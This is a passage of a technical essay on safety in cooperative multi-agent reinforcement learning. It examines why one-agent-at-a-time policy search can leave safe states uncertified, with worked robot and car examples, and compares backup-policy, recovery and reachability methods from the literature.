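| Robot 1 turns | 0 | −1.62 |
| Robot 1 goes straight | −1.62 | −0.81 |

Suppose the search starts with both robots going straight. If robot 1 alone turned, the value would fall from −0.81 to −1.62, so it keeps going straight. The same is true for robot 2. The search therefore stops immediately at a person-by-person optimum that ends in a collision. The state is nevertheless in the maximal safe set, so it is one of the safe but uncertified states.

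If the search starts with only robot 1 turning, the outcome depends on which robot updates first. If robot 2 does, it compares 0 for turning with −1.62 for going straight, so it turns and the team is safe. If robot 1 does, it compares −1.62 for turning with −0.81 for going straight, so it switches to going straight. Robot 2 then has no reason to turn, and the search ends in the same collision as before. The value has improved from −1.62 to −0.81, but the identified safe set has not grown. Simultaneous updates would be no better, because robot 1 would switch to going straight while robot 2 switched to turning, and they would keep swapping roles every round.

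Bertsekas gives an example with the same structure, and Li and Azizan acknowledge that the outcome depends on the initial policy and the order of updates. If all four starting combinations are equally likely, the plank search succeeds half the time. One remedy is to repeat the search from random starts. The team can then use whichever run's policy works in a given state.

Restarts work less well for larger teams. Suppose ten robots carry the load, all ten have to turn, and every failed attempt is worse the more robots turn. A robot then gains from turning only if the other nine already do. A random start succeeds if all ten turn, or if nine turn and the remaining robot updates first, which together have a probability of 1 in 512. Each run needs at least 20 comparisons in this state, so 512 runs need more than 10,000, while comparing all the joint actions would take 1,024.

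### When the two optima coincide

The distinction between the two kinds of optimum comes from team decision theory, which studies decision makers who share a goal but may have different information. Jacob Marschak introduced such problems in 1955. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) gives the formal definitions and uses "person-by-person optimal" and "Nash equilibrium" as synonyms. Every team optimum is person-by-person optimal, but not every person-by-person optimum is a team optimum. In much of this literature the difficulty is missing information, whereas the plank robots fail even though both see the full state.

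Roy Radner gave the best-known condition for the converse in 1962. It covers static teams, in which no member's action affects what another member observes. If the cost is convex and differentiable in the members' actions, and a further technical condition holds, a strategy is team-optimal when no member can lower the expected cost by slightly changing its own strategy. Later work relaxed the technical condition. Differentiability matters because it makes the slope in any joint direction a weighted sum of the individual members' slopes, so if those are all zero, no small joint change lowers the expected cost. Convexity rules out a better strategy further away. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) has a similar result for systems that evolve in continuous time.

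Li and Azizan mention convexity as the kind of assumption team optimality usually requires. For a safety value, concavity (the equivalent when agents are maximising) would not be enough, because taking a minimum creates kinks. Suppose the plank robots can shift sideways by any distances a and b, and the constraint function at the next step is the smaller of 2a − b − 1 and 2b − a − 1, which is concave. If neither robot moves, the function equals −1, and any shift by one robot alone lowers it. If both shift by 1, it equals 0 and the constraint holds. Searching one robot at a time therefore gets stuck at a = b = 0, a kink where Radner's result doesn't apply.

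Costs have no slopes when actions are discrete. In *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces*, de Waal and van Schuppen (2000) explain that the older proofs compare two strategies by blending them, which requires continuous actions. They replace convexity with *multimodularity*. For two yes-or-no decisions, this requires among other things that the costs of "both" and "neither" add up to at least the costs of the two mixed cases. If the plank's cost is the size of the violation, "both" and "neither" add up to 0 + 1 and the mixed cases to 2 + 2, so the plank does not meet this condition. Even multimodular problems can have several person-by-person optima, but for a class of two-player teams, de Waal and van Schuppen show in which direction a better strategy would lie.

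Bauso and Pesenti show that, for yes-or-no decisions where no two joint decisions have the same cost, one-at-a-time search reaches the team optimum from every starting point if and only if there is just one joint decision that no member can improve alone. One of their examples shows that two agents who look stuck may not be stuck in a larger team. While agent 3 chooses 0, neither agent 1 nor agent 2 can lower the cost alone if both choose 0, at a cost of 0, or if both choose 1, at a cost of 2, because the mixed choices cost 4 and 6. But agent 3 can always lower the cost by switching to 1. When agents 1 and 2 both choose 1, this switch lowers the cost from 2 to −15. Agent 2 then switches to 0, and the team reaches its optimum of −16.

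Bauso and Pesenti know of no generally easy way to tell in advance whether a problem meets this condition, and even when it does, the search can take exponentially many steps. They do find narrower classes of problems that a computer can recognise in polynomial time, including one where the search succeeds from a suitable starting point.

### The same failure in cooperative learning

Researchers who train cooperative agents for reward have encountered the same problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reduces it to two agents with two actions. Both earn K if both choose 1 and nothing if both choose 0, but the team loses P if only one agent switches from 0 to 1. The agents have no conflict of interest, yet neither gains by switching first. The paper traces this example to a penalty game that Claus and Boutilier studied in 1998.

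Learners that try random actions can escape some of these traps. If robot 2 turns with probability q, turning gives robot 1 an average value of −1.62(1 − q), and going straight gives −1.62q − 0.81(1 − q). Turning is better once q exceeds 1/3, so robots that start by turning half the time would learn to pass the post. But these values are averages, and Li and Azizan's definition for random outcomes uses the worst possible outcome, so any joint policy in which both robots turn only some of the time would score −1.62.

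The average value also shows why separate policies make the search difficult. If both robots turn with the same probability p, independently of each other, the average value is −0.81 − 1.62p + 2.43p². It falls from −0.81 at p = 0 to −1.08 at p = 1/3, then rises to 0 at p = 1. If a central controller instead used a single coin flip to choose between "both turn" and "neither turns", the average would rise steadily as "both turn" became more likely. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) shows more generally that restricting agents to independent policies turns a linear problem into one with poor local optima, even when every agent observes everything. The paper measures convergence by the *Nash gap*, which is based on how much any agent could gain by changing its policy alone, so the gap is zero for two robots stuck in front of the post.

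Exploration can also steer agents toward the worse outcome, a failure known as *relative overgeneralisation*. In a gridworld from *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two agents do best at location (2, 2), but they incur a penalty of 10 if one strays to a neighbouring position. Location (4, 4) gives a lower reward, but mistakes there do less harm. Learners that average over their partner's erratic behaviour often settle there. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains this as a conflict between the better equilibrium and the less risky one, and attributes the same conflict to the two-action game. That seems wrong, because with two actions and a shared payoff the better equilibrium is also the less risky one, so the conflict needs at least three actions.

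Optimistic learning rules counter this by giving more weight to the outcomes an action produces when the partner cooperates. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* treats such rules as ways of selecting an equilibrium. Optimism would be dangerous in the values that certify states as safe, but it could still guide the search if the algorithm then evaluates the resulting policy without optimism.

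### Larger steps and better starts

Letting agents update in pairs would free the plank robots, because both could turn in the same update. Bauso and Pesenti study updates in groups of m agents. Ten agents with five actions each form 45 pairs with 25 joint actions per pair, so a round takes 1,125 comparisons. With groups of three, it takes 15,000. Values still never fall, but the search can get stuck wherever more than m agents have to change together. Bertsekas also considers updating selected subsets of agents, but warns that this may offer no meaningful guarantee of success.

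Bertsekas also describes a reformulation that lets the agents still reach the team optimum. It treats their choices within one time step as a sequence, with an artificial intermediate state after each choice, so that an agent's policy can depend on what earlier agents have just chosen. Robot 2 would then learn to turn if robot 1 turns, even while robot 1 is still going straight, and turning would be worth 0 to robot 1 in the next round. The drawback is the number of intermediate states. With ten agents and five actions, there are 2,441,405 for every real state. Bertsekas's practical algorithm, like Li and Azizan's, leaves out the intermediate states and uses policies that depend only on the real state.

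It is less clear how often the search gets stuck in realistic problems. Bertsekas tested a single round of improvement on a team of "spiders" chasing a "fly" across a grid, starting from a simple rule that sends each spider along the shortest path. Updating the spiders in turn worked about as well as comparing all their joint moves, and the spiders learned to encircle the fly in both cases. He suspects that simple starting policies are rarely person-by-person optimal, but repeated rounds always end at a policy that is. *Multiagent Value Iteration Algorithms in Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that such a policy may be adequate in practice but "may offer no guarantees of quality". Li and Azizan's experiments measure reward and constraint violations, not how much of the maximal safe set the search finds.

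## States that are safe but cannot be certified

When the safety search stops, Li and Azizan sort all states into three kinds:

- In the identified safe set, the joint safety policy that the search found avoids all violations.
- Outside the maximal safe set, every joint policy eventually violates the constraint.
- Between the two lie the safe but uncertified states. Some joint policy avoids all violations from there, but the one that the search found does not.

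A state is safe here if some joint policy satisfies the constraint from that state, whether or not the team has that policy. If the team follows its own safety policy from a safe but uncertified state, it violates the constraint, just as it would from a doomed state.

Li and Azizan call the identified safe set of a converged search a "maximal identifiable" controlled invariant set, meaning that no agent can enlarge it by changing its own policy alone. It may not be the largest set that could be identified. Runs with different starting points or update orders may end with different sets, neither of which has to contain the other, so whether a safe state is certified can depend on chance. In the extreme case, the identified safe set is empty and no state in the maximal safe set is certified.

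With one agent and exact values, this middle group disappears because policy iteration compares every action in every state and reaches the optimal safety value. In a team, the group arises from comparing only one agent's actions at a time.

### Two states with the same value

The plank robots from the earlier example are stuck at −0.81 if both go straight, although turning together would take them past the post. Suppose a second state is identical except that a wall behind the post makes turning together fail too, with h = −3 from the next step on.

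| Joint action | Value in the original state | Value in the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Neither robot turns | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Only one robot turns | −1.62 | −1.62 |
| Both robots turn | 0 | −2.43 |
| Best of these | 0 | −0.81 |

A search that starts with both robots going straight examines only the first two rows, so it stops at −0.81 in both states. In the original state it stops there because the robots fail to coordinate, while in the twin no joint policy can do better.

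Both values are correct for the current policy, which hits the post in both states. But each is only a lower bound on the optimal value Vₕ*. Since safe states have an optimal value of 0, the robots can determine only that Vₕ* lies between −0.81 and 0, so the state could be either safe or doomed.

The size of the value doesn't separate safe states from doomed ones either. A doomed state can have a value just below 0 if its violation is still far away, so it can look far better than the original plank state, which is safe.

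One successful joint policy proves that a state is safe, but proving that a state is doomed requires ruling out every joint policy. This is easy for the twin, because there are only four joint actions and each leads to a violation at the next step. For a large team, it would require comparing joint actions, which the one-agent-at-a-time search is designed to avoid.

Li and Azizan describe doomed states and safe but uncertified states as "inseparable" given a locally optimal safety value function. This is slightly overstated, since the agents can observe that a state with h(x) < 0 is outside the maximal safe set. The claim holds for allowed states, but only if the agents have no information besides the safety values. Other knowledge can separate some states. For the two oncoming cars, for example, the formula for stopping distance shows, without any search, that a state with a 70 m gap is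 doomed.

### Other reasons for a missing certificate

Safe states can also go uncertified for reasons other than a stuck team search, and most of these reasons affect single agents too. They call for different remedies, depending partly on whether the method already has a policy that works. In Li and Azizan's exact theory, the policy fails from every uncertified state, but an approximate check can also reject states from which the policy would succeed.

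| Why the certificate is missing | Does the method already have a policy that works? | What could certify the state |
|---|---|---|
| The team search stopped at a poor person-by-person optimum | No | A joint change by several agents, or a new start |
| The backup policy is too weak | No | A different backup policy |
| The check covers too short a time | Yes | A longer horizon, or a larger set to reach |
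| The learned safety value is wrong | Perhaps | A better fit, or a separate test |
| The model rests on too little data | Perhaps | More observations |

Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from an obstacle, but this time the lane beside it is free. If the backup policy is full braking, the check rejects the state, because the car needs 40 m to stop. But the car has 1.5 seconds to steer around the obstacle. If a sideways shift of 2 m is enough to clear it, the car can get past by accelerating sideways at about 3.6 m/s², first in one direction and then in the other, and then brake in the free lane. The state is safe, and the failed check only shows that braking alone doesn't work. Kim and colleagues list as a limit of all the backup-based filters they review that a poor or overly aggressive backup policy shrinks the recoverable region.

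A longer horizon helps only when the backup policy works but needs more time than the check covers, as with the gently braking car that fails a five-second check on an empty road. It doesn't help when the policy itself is too weak. In the inverted pendulum example in *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023), the horizon already gives the largest set that the single backup policy can certify, so the paper adds more backup policies instead of lengthening the horizon.

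Learned value functions can label unsafe states as safe or fail to certify safe ones. In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025), the pretrained functions labelled areas near a hazard as safe. Fine-tuning then pushed the networks toward conditions that a verifier can check. With an ordinary network, this often left an empty safe set, particularly for a unicycle and a robot arm. The systems had not changed, so in these cases the network's structure left every state in the maximal safe set uncertified. A network with a multiplicative structure kept a verifiable safe set in every task.

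Reported error rates can miss safe states that a method fails to certify. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* counts a false negative when the learned value is unsafe but the policy succeeds in simulation. If the learned policy fails from a state where a better one would succeed, rejecting that state counts as correct. By this measure, the stuck plank robots would have no false negatives. The paper also reports how much of the state space the value function labels safe, and how much of it passes a statistical test with a violation rate of at most 1 percent. Those figures can be used to compare methods with each other, but not with the maximal safe set, which is unknown for large systems.

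### Too little data

A method may also fail to certify a state because the dynamics aren't known well enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) studies a single agent that has to learn its dynamics while it acts. The agent models them with a *Gaussian process*, which gives each prediction a standard deviation that is large where there are few observations nearby. The agent starts with a simple linear backup policy and a small set of states that this policy is known to keep the system inside.

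Goodall and Belardinelli call a state recoverable if, after the system takes the task policy's proposed action once, the backup policy brings it into the small set within N steps without a violation. Disturbances and sensor noise are random, so recovery is never certain. They therefore call a state *ε-recoverable* if recovery succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε.

To test this, the method predicts the trajectory step by step and puts an ellipsoid around each predicted state, large enough to contain the true state with the required probability. Every ellipsoid must fit inside the constraint set, and the last one must also fit inside the small set. If the test fails, the backup policy takes over.

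The ellipsoids grow with both the real disturbances and the uncertainty due to limited data. Suppose the model predicts that a car will stop 3 m short of a wall, with a standard deviation of 1 m. For ε = 0.0001 the margin must be about 3.7 standard deviations, or 3.7 m, so the state cannot be certified. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.5 m, the required margin falls to 1.9 m and the same state can be certified. It may have been ε-recoverable all along. However, more data can't reduce the margin below what the real disturbances require.

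A shorter recovery horizon N also makes the test more restrictive, but Goodall and Belardinelli find that increasing N beyond a certain length makes no significant difference.

Hopper is a simulated robot with 11 observed variables that has to hop forward without falling. In one experiment, the backup policy took over at every step of the 1,000-step episodes, so the learned task policy never got to act. The robot never fell and collected the full survival reward of 1,000. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant takeovers to the quality of the backup controller and the size of the set verified for it, so the main obstacle was apparently not the data. The formal guarantee is weaker than the observed result, because it allows a risk of 0.0001 per step, which adds up to 10 percent over an episode.

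In a team, the other agents are a further source of uncertainty. Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh, in *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes*, consider agents that don't know one another's policies, such as Mars rovers exploring a region without communicating. Each rover must avoid dangerous terrain (individual safety), and no two rovers may occupy the same region (joint safety). A rover regards an action as safe only if it passes three tests:

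- A Gaussian process models how safe each location is. The lower end of its confidence interval, averaged over the places where the rover may end up, must be above a threshold.
- The rover must be likely to land in a state from which it can return to places it already knows to be safe.
- The estimated probability of avoiding a jointly unsafe configuration must be high enough. For this estimate the rover fits a family of common exploration strategies to what the other rovers have done so far.

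Each test can reject safe actions. The return requirement rules out driving down a ledge onto a flat plain, even if the rover could stay safely on the plain forever. The joint safety test can reject a move over safe ground because the partner is hard to predict. Li and Azizan's agents don't have this problem during the search, since each updates its policy against the known policies of the others.

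### When a doomed state passes as safe

The opposite error, certifying a doomed state, is usually much more harmful. A team that starts inside the identified safe set avoids safe states that have no certificate and loses the reward it could have earned there, though later training may still add those states to the set. But if the team enters a wrongly certified state in pursuit of reward, no action can then prevent the violation. The error can also spread to neighbouring states, because their certificates may depend on the wrongly certified one. Since the task policy searches for the most rewarding action that the check permits, it can steer the team toward states where the check is wrong.

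Suppose a false certificate is 1,000 times as bad as a missing one. Certifying a state is then worthwhile only if the probability that it is safe exceeds 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 percent.

However, a missing certificate can be harmful. If the team starts in a safe but uncertified state, its safety policy leads to a violation that another joint policy would have avoided.

A common way to certify fewer unsafe states is to raise the threshold, so that a state is certified only if its learned value is above some δ, rather than at least 0. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) chooses δ by *conformal prediction*, which derives an error bound from the learned function's mistakes on sampled states. With a confidence chosen by the user, the probability that a state above the threshold is unsafe is then at most ε. However, the higher threshold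 also leaves safe states with learned values between 0 and δ uncertified.

*ConDR* (2026) instead trains the value function to err on the side of caution. Two earlier methods, DeepReach and MADR, could match its safety when their thresholds were shifted far enough, but they then intervened more often. On the Air3D benchmark, they also labelled more of the state space unsafe than ConDR did at the same rate of missed danger. On the larger Air6D benchmark, the difference was at most 0.0003 of the state space, so this advantage may not carry over to other systems.

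### Enlarging the identified safe set

Updating the agents in pairs frees the plank robots. It also resolves the ambiguity in the twin case, because a search over pairs covers every joint action when there are only two robots. In a larger team some ambiguity remains, because three or more agents may have to change their actions together.

*Quality Guarantees on K-Optimal Solutions for Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Pearce and Tambe, 2007) gives the first guarantees on the quality of *k-optimal* solutions, which no group of k or fewer agents can improve. The guarantees depend on which agents' choices interact, not on the specific costs and rewards. It is unclear how much they would help with certification. A near-optimal solution may be good enough when the goal is reward, but a joint safety policy whose value is just below 0 still violates the constraint.

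Restarts are another option if the team keeps every run's policy. In each state, all the agents follow the policy of the lowest-numbered run that certifies that state. The union of the runs' safe sets is then controlled invariant, for the same reason that the union of any two such sets is. With K runs, the team switches policies at most K − 1 times, because each policy keeps the state inside its own run's safe set and the team switches only when the state enters the safe set of a lower-numbered run.

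For this to work, the agents have to remember which policy certifies which state. Suppose one run takes the plank past the post on the left and another on the right. If the robots follow different runs, or if both average the two actions, the plank hits the post. With a fixed numbering and a full view of the state, the robots choose the same run without communicating.

Several runs together can even certify a state that none of them certifies alone. Suppose run 1 passes a first post but jams at a second, while run 2 passes the second post but jams at the first. From a state before both posts, either run ends in a collision. Let the robots always follow the run with the highest safety value in the current state. If both collisions are equally bad, the robots begin with run 1, because its collision is further away and its value is less negative. Once they pass the first post, run 2 has value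 0 and they switch to it. From every state, this rule is at least as safe as the best single run, by the same argument that shows the values never fall during the search.

Combining runs in this way can greatly increase the chance of success. Suppose there are 20 posts in a row, ten steps apart, and a run with random starting actions has an even chance of passing each one. A single run has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20. Ten combined runs pass all of them with probability (1 − 1/1,024)²⁰, or about 98 percent. By contrast, the ten robots that all had to turn in a single state need about 1,180 runs for a 90 percent chance of success.

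If the values are learned, the union also includes every run's false certificates. If each of ten runs wrongly certifies 1 percent of the doomed states and the errors are independent, the union wrongly certifies almost 10 percent of them.

*SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) also combines sets, using a safety filter built on control barrier functions. Each barrier function guarantees a suitable action only inside its own set, so a filter that enforces all of them across the union may leave no permitted action. The *SafeSpace* filter adds a variable that can relax the conditions belonging to sets other than the one that certifies the current state. If the remaining conditions are compatible, the filter works on the whole union and its output changes continuously. In two simulated spacecraft problems, where tight limits on the controls left only small certified regions, combining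 the regions significantly enlarged the area of safe operation.

Methods that rely on a backup policy certify more states when that policy is better. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) separates the tasks of reaching the small invariant set and staying in it, which one controller usually handles. The car in front of the obstacle could then use one controller to swerve into the free lane and slow down, and another to stay stopped.

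*Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026) keeps the same backup policy and horizon but stores regions that have already passed the check. The method covers parts of earlier backup trajectories with small balls in the state space, arranged so that the backup policy provably takes the system from one ball to the next and finally into the invariant set. A new prediction only has to end in one of the stored balls. With a five-second horizon, the gently braking car can at first qualify only at speeds up to 12.5 m/s. Once the method has stored suitable slower states, a car at 20 m/s can also qualify, because it slows to 7.5 m/s within five seconds. It still needs 80 m of free road, since the backup policy has not changed. In a quadrotor simulation, the method completed the task safely with a shorter horizon than the standard version.

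The backup policy can also be learned. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a single agent's backup policy to minimise the probability of ever violating the constraint. For any policy, the states where this probability is below ε lie inside a maximal set, which contains every state from which some policy keeps the probability below ε. *RECREG* proves that an optimal backup policy attains this maximal set for every ε between 0 and 1. A team would need an optimal joint backup policy for the same result, and finding one again means searching over joint actions.

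## Why safety comes before reward in uncertified states

A team in an uncertified state (any state outside the identified safe set) still has to choose its next joint action. It can pursue the task at the risk that the state is unsafe, or it can follow its safety policy, although that policy leads to a violation from there. Li and Azizan have the team follow the safety policy in every uncertified state, including those that are in fact safe.

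### One objective inside the identified safe set, another outside

Let S be the identified safe set of the converged safety search. The team looks for a joint policy π that maximises the average, over all possible starting states x, of

- the reward value V^π(x) if x is in S,
- the safety value Vₕ^π(x) if x is outside S.

In every state in S, the team takes the most rewarding joint actions, subject only to the condition that the next state is also in S. The team ignores reward when it chooses actions outside S.

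Rewards and safety values have different units, but averaging them doesn't require an exchange rate because the two depend on different actions. A team that starts in S never leaves it, so its reward doesn't depend on what the policy does outside S. A team that starts outside S may enter it later, but it commits no violations after that, so its safety value depends only on its actions before it enters. Multiplying all rewards by a thousand would therefore leave the best policy unchanged.

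The simpler problem of maximising reward while requiring h ≥ 0 at every step from every starting state has no solution if even one possible starting state is doomed. Single-agent methods also avoid this by dividing the states. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which learns from a fixed data set, maximises reward in feasible states and minimises the size of future violations in the rest. With one agent and exact values, the rest are the doomed states, but in a team they also include safe states that are uncertified, so Li and Azizan need a further argument for giving up reward in those safe states.

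### Four premises

Their argument is short, and it can be broken down into four premises:

1. Agents may pursue reward only where they have a guarantee of safety.
2. In an uncertified state, they have no such guarantee.
3. The state may be doomed.
4. A violation is worse than a loss of reward.

Requiring a guarantee is a value judgement, and how convincing it is depends on what h measures. Li and Azizan give the example of driving, where cars must avoid collisions under all circumstances. But their test tasks also include speed limits. In one task, two or three agents control the joints of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and its speed is limited to 2.5. Running at 2.6 violates the constraint but causes no damage. A designer might reasonably accept briefly exceeding the limit in return for reward.

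By definition, this method offers no guarantee in an uncertified state, though a separate check of some backup policy might. The safety policy has no guarantee there either, and if the values are exact, it is certain to violate the constraint. The lack of a guarantee therefore applies to both options and is no reason to prefer the safety policy.

Even if a crash is unavoidable, the team still has reason to put safety before reward, because its actions can make the crash less severe. The braking car from the earlier example, 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, hits it at 10 m/s with full braking. Without braking, it hits at 20 m/s, with four times the energy.

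The fourth premise compares the wrong things, because the safety policy also ends in a violation. It should compare the extra damage from pursuing reward with the reward the team would otherwise give up. Li and Azizan's objective doesn't account for the size of either. If the safety policy has a value of −0.30 and a reward-seeking policy has −0.31, the team follows the safety policy even if the reward-seeking policy would have finished the task first.

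The argument for putting safety first is stronger when it rests on the team's ignorance of the risk. If a violation does far more harm than a completed task does good, pursuing reward is worthwhile only if it barely raises the probability of a violation. A team without a certificate can rarely estimate that probability precisely enough to tell. This version of the argument is convincing for collisions but weak for speed limits.

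### Limiting damage without a rescue

Copying the safety policy into the task policy can't make uncertified states safe. Li and Azizan prove that the final task policy stays safe if and only if it starts in the identified safe set.

For example, the plank robots' search has stopped with both going straight, so under the two-fold objective they hit the post with h = −1, although turning together would have avoided any violation. The objective does prevent one robot from turning alone to gain reward, which would lower h to −2.

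But if turning earned a reward for each robot, a team that pursued reward would turn together and stay safe. Here, putting safety first causes the collision. In the twin state, where a wall behind the post makes turning together fail too, pursuing the same reward would give a value of −2.43, compared with −0.81 for the safety policy. The robots can't tell the two states apart, and turning together has the better average value only if the probability that there is no wall exceeds two thirds.

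### Which damage counts

Maximising the safety value limits the worst discounted violation, so the team can improve the value by postponing a violation. With γ = 0.9, a violation of depth 1 (h = −1) at step 10 has a value of −0.31, and one of depth 0.5 at step 1 has a value of −0.41, so the team chooses the deeper violation because it comes later. With γ = 0.99, the values are −0.90 and −0.49, and the team chooses the shallower one. The discount factor therefore determines how much deeper a violation the team will accept in order to delay it.

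Delay can be useful if it gives a human time to intervene, but Li and Azizan's deterministic model doesn't include such interventions.

The definition of h matters just as much. Suppose h is −1 for any collision and a time step lasts 0.1 seconds. The car near the wall then has a value of −0.11 with full braking and −0.19 without. It brakes only because braking delays the impact by half a second. Impact speed makes no difference unless the designer includes it in h.

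Repeated violations aren't added together either. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead minimises the discounted sum of costs in infeasible states, so both the size and the number of violations count. The table compares three possible futures by this sum, by Li and Azizan's discounted worst violation, and by the undiscounted worst violation, which the value function in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* measures. Smaller numbers are better, and γ is 0.9.

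| Violations | Discounted worst | Undiscounted worst | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0.5 at step 1 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Depth 1 at steps 10 and 11 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Depth 0.4 at each of steps 1 to 20 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 3.16 |

When violations are summed, many scratches can outweigh one serious crash, but the team still has a reason to limit violations after the worst one. Under some assumptions, *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* guarantees that the agent returns to the feasible set with the smallest discounted sum of violations, whenever a return is possible. Li and Azizan's form uses the worst discounted violation instead, so once that violation is unavoidable, the value no longer depends on whether the team returns to safety afterwards.

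### How a team gets into an uncertified state

In theory, a team that starts in the identified safe set never leaves it. But the team may start outside it, for example when a human driver hands over control during an emergency. The two-fold objective explicitly covers such starting states.

The real system can also differ from the model. A car at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² is safe 45 m from the wall. If a wet road reduces its braking to 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid hitting the wall from the same state.

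During training, most states may be uncertified. In Li and Azizan's algorithm, the identified safe set starts empty and can stay very small for some time. In their HalfCheetah experiments, their method's neural-network version quickly learned to run faster and heavily violated the speed limit before learning to respect it. A team that strictly applied the two-fold objective would hardly pursue speed with so few certified states, so the early violations presumably came from wrong certificates or from a task policy that had not yet learned to copy the safety policy.

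After training, a wrong certificate can still let the task policy enter a doomed state. The estimate may turn negative only shortly before the violation, so the safety policy takes over with little time left.

### When the fallback is unreliable

Handing control to a separate policy when safety is in doubt predates Li and Azizan's work. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a single agent's task policy only for reward and a separate recovery policy only to reduce the risk of violations. A learned *safety critic* estimates the discounted probability of a future violation for each action the task policy proposes. If this estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The critic and the recovery policy learn first from recorded violations, so the agent has to cause fewer itself. In six simulated tasks, the ratio of successes to violations was 2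 to 20 times as high as with the next best method.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when violations occurred. The recovery policy was in control for 83 to 86 percent of violations in a maze, depending on the version of the method, and for 95 to 98 percent in a task where a robot had to pull out one block without toppling others. In these cases the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations, so the critic had not detected the danger.

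These percentages cover only the failures, so they don't show how often recovery succeeded. They also count a late alarm as a failure of the recovery policy, even if failure was already unavoidable when the alarm came.

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) measured the success rate directly, again with single agents. They trained three simulated legged robots, each with a fixed backup policy that took over whenever the robot left a hand-chosen region around its upright posture. Afterwards, they replayed the backup policy from every recorded takeover in a training run and counted how often the robot recovered without falling. In the full method, the task policy also learns to imitate the backup policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries. The table compares the full method with a version that lacks this imitation.

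| Robot | Takeovers, full method | Recovered | Takeovers, no imitation | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 80,546 | 99.8% | 338,671 | 100.0% |
| Ant (four legs) | 16,366 | 91.3% | 35,150 | 70.4% |
| Go1 (robot dog) | 94,212 | 97.0% | 255,881 | 97.4% |

On Ant, the same backup policy failed in about 9 percent of takeovers with the full method and 30 percent without imitation. Daneshmand and colleagues suggest that imitation steers the robot toward states where the weak backup policy works. Each figure comes from only one training run, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

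An unreliable backup policy can make training less safe than having no backup. On Ant, standard training without a backup averaged about 38,000 falls, while two comparison methods with the same backup policy averaged about 52,000 and 55,000. SafeExplorer averaged 866. One of the two comparison methods used Recovery RL's way of handling training data, but not its safety critic. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which the robot keeps returning to dangerous states, recovery keeps failing, and the task policy never learns to avoid those states. On a fourth robot, weak backup policies led to about three times as many falls as standard training.

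Training the backup policy also caused 17,723 falls on Ant. If we include these falls, SafeExplorer has 2 times fewer falls than standard training, rather than 43 times fewer. Daneshmand and colleagues point out that the backup policy's falls can happen in a simulator or a controlled rig, where they do less harm.

The recovery rates don't apply directly to Li and Azizan's uncertified states, where the exact safety policy never succeeds. SafeExplorer's region is a cautious choice, and the robots could recover from most of the states in which they left it. With learned values, Li and Azizan's safety policy may also rescue the team from some uncertified states. But the Ant results show that whether it does depends on how good the safety policy is and where the task policy leads the team.

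### Lost reward

A team that gives up reward in every state it cannot certify as safe may achieve very little. Li and Azizan note that if the identified safe set is empty, the task policy becomes a copy of the safety policy in every state. The team then ignores its task and still violates the constraint from every starting state.

If the certified set isn't empty and the team starts inside it, the objective for uncertified states doesn't reduce reward, because the team never enters one. Any loss of reward comes from requiring the team to stay inside the set. Suppose two warehouse robots could reach their destination in 20 seconds through a narrow aisle, but have a certificate only for a detour that takes 60 seconds. This requirement then adds 40 seconds to every trip. Dropping it would save that time but send the robots into an aisle where their own safety policy leads to a collision. Certifying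 the aisle, for instance by restarting the safety search or updating the robots in pairs, would save the time without that risk.

### Exploring without putting reward first

Another objection is that agents avoiding uncertified states may never learn which ones are safe. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) warns that safety filters can make exploration arbitrarily bad. The paper's own method starts with at least one policy that meets a limit on expected total cost and enlarges the safe set from there. It learns a model of the dynamics with error bounds, then calculates each policy's highest expected cost under any model that still fits the data. It permits policies for which this cost is within the limit, and policies similar enough to one of them.

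Suppose the cost limit is 10 and a permitted policy has a cost of at most 6 under every plausible model. Any policy whose differences from it can add at most 4 is then permitted too. The agent follows the permitted policy that leads through the states it knows least about. If the new data lower the bound from 6 to 3, policies that can add at most 7 are also permitted. The agent pursues reward only after a fixed number of such episodes.

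So exploration doesn't require putting reward before safety. The guarantee from As and colleagues covers only a single agent's expected total cost, not every step, and their method must start from a safe policy. More data wouldn't free the plank robots, because their model of the dynamics is already exact.

In a simulator, where violations do no harm, designers can let the agents pursue reward from uncertified states and then compute the safety value of the resulting joint policy. The policy certifies any state where this value is at least 0. The plank robots that earn a reward for turning would certify their state this way. Li and Azizan's safety search runs independently of the task policy and doesn't use policies found this way, but their argument doesn't rule out using them. It concerns what the team should do when it has no certificate, and a successful policy would provide one.

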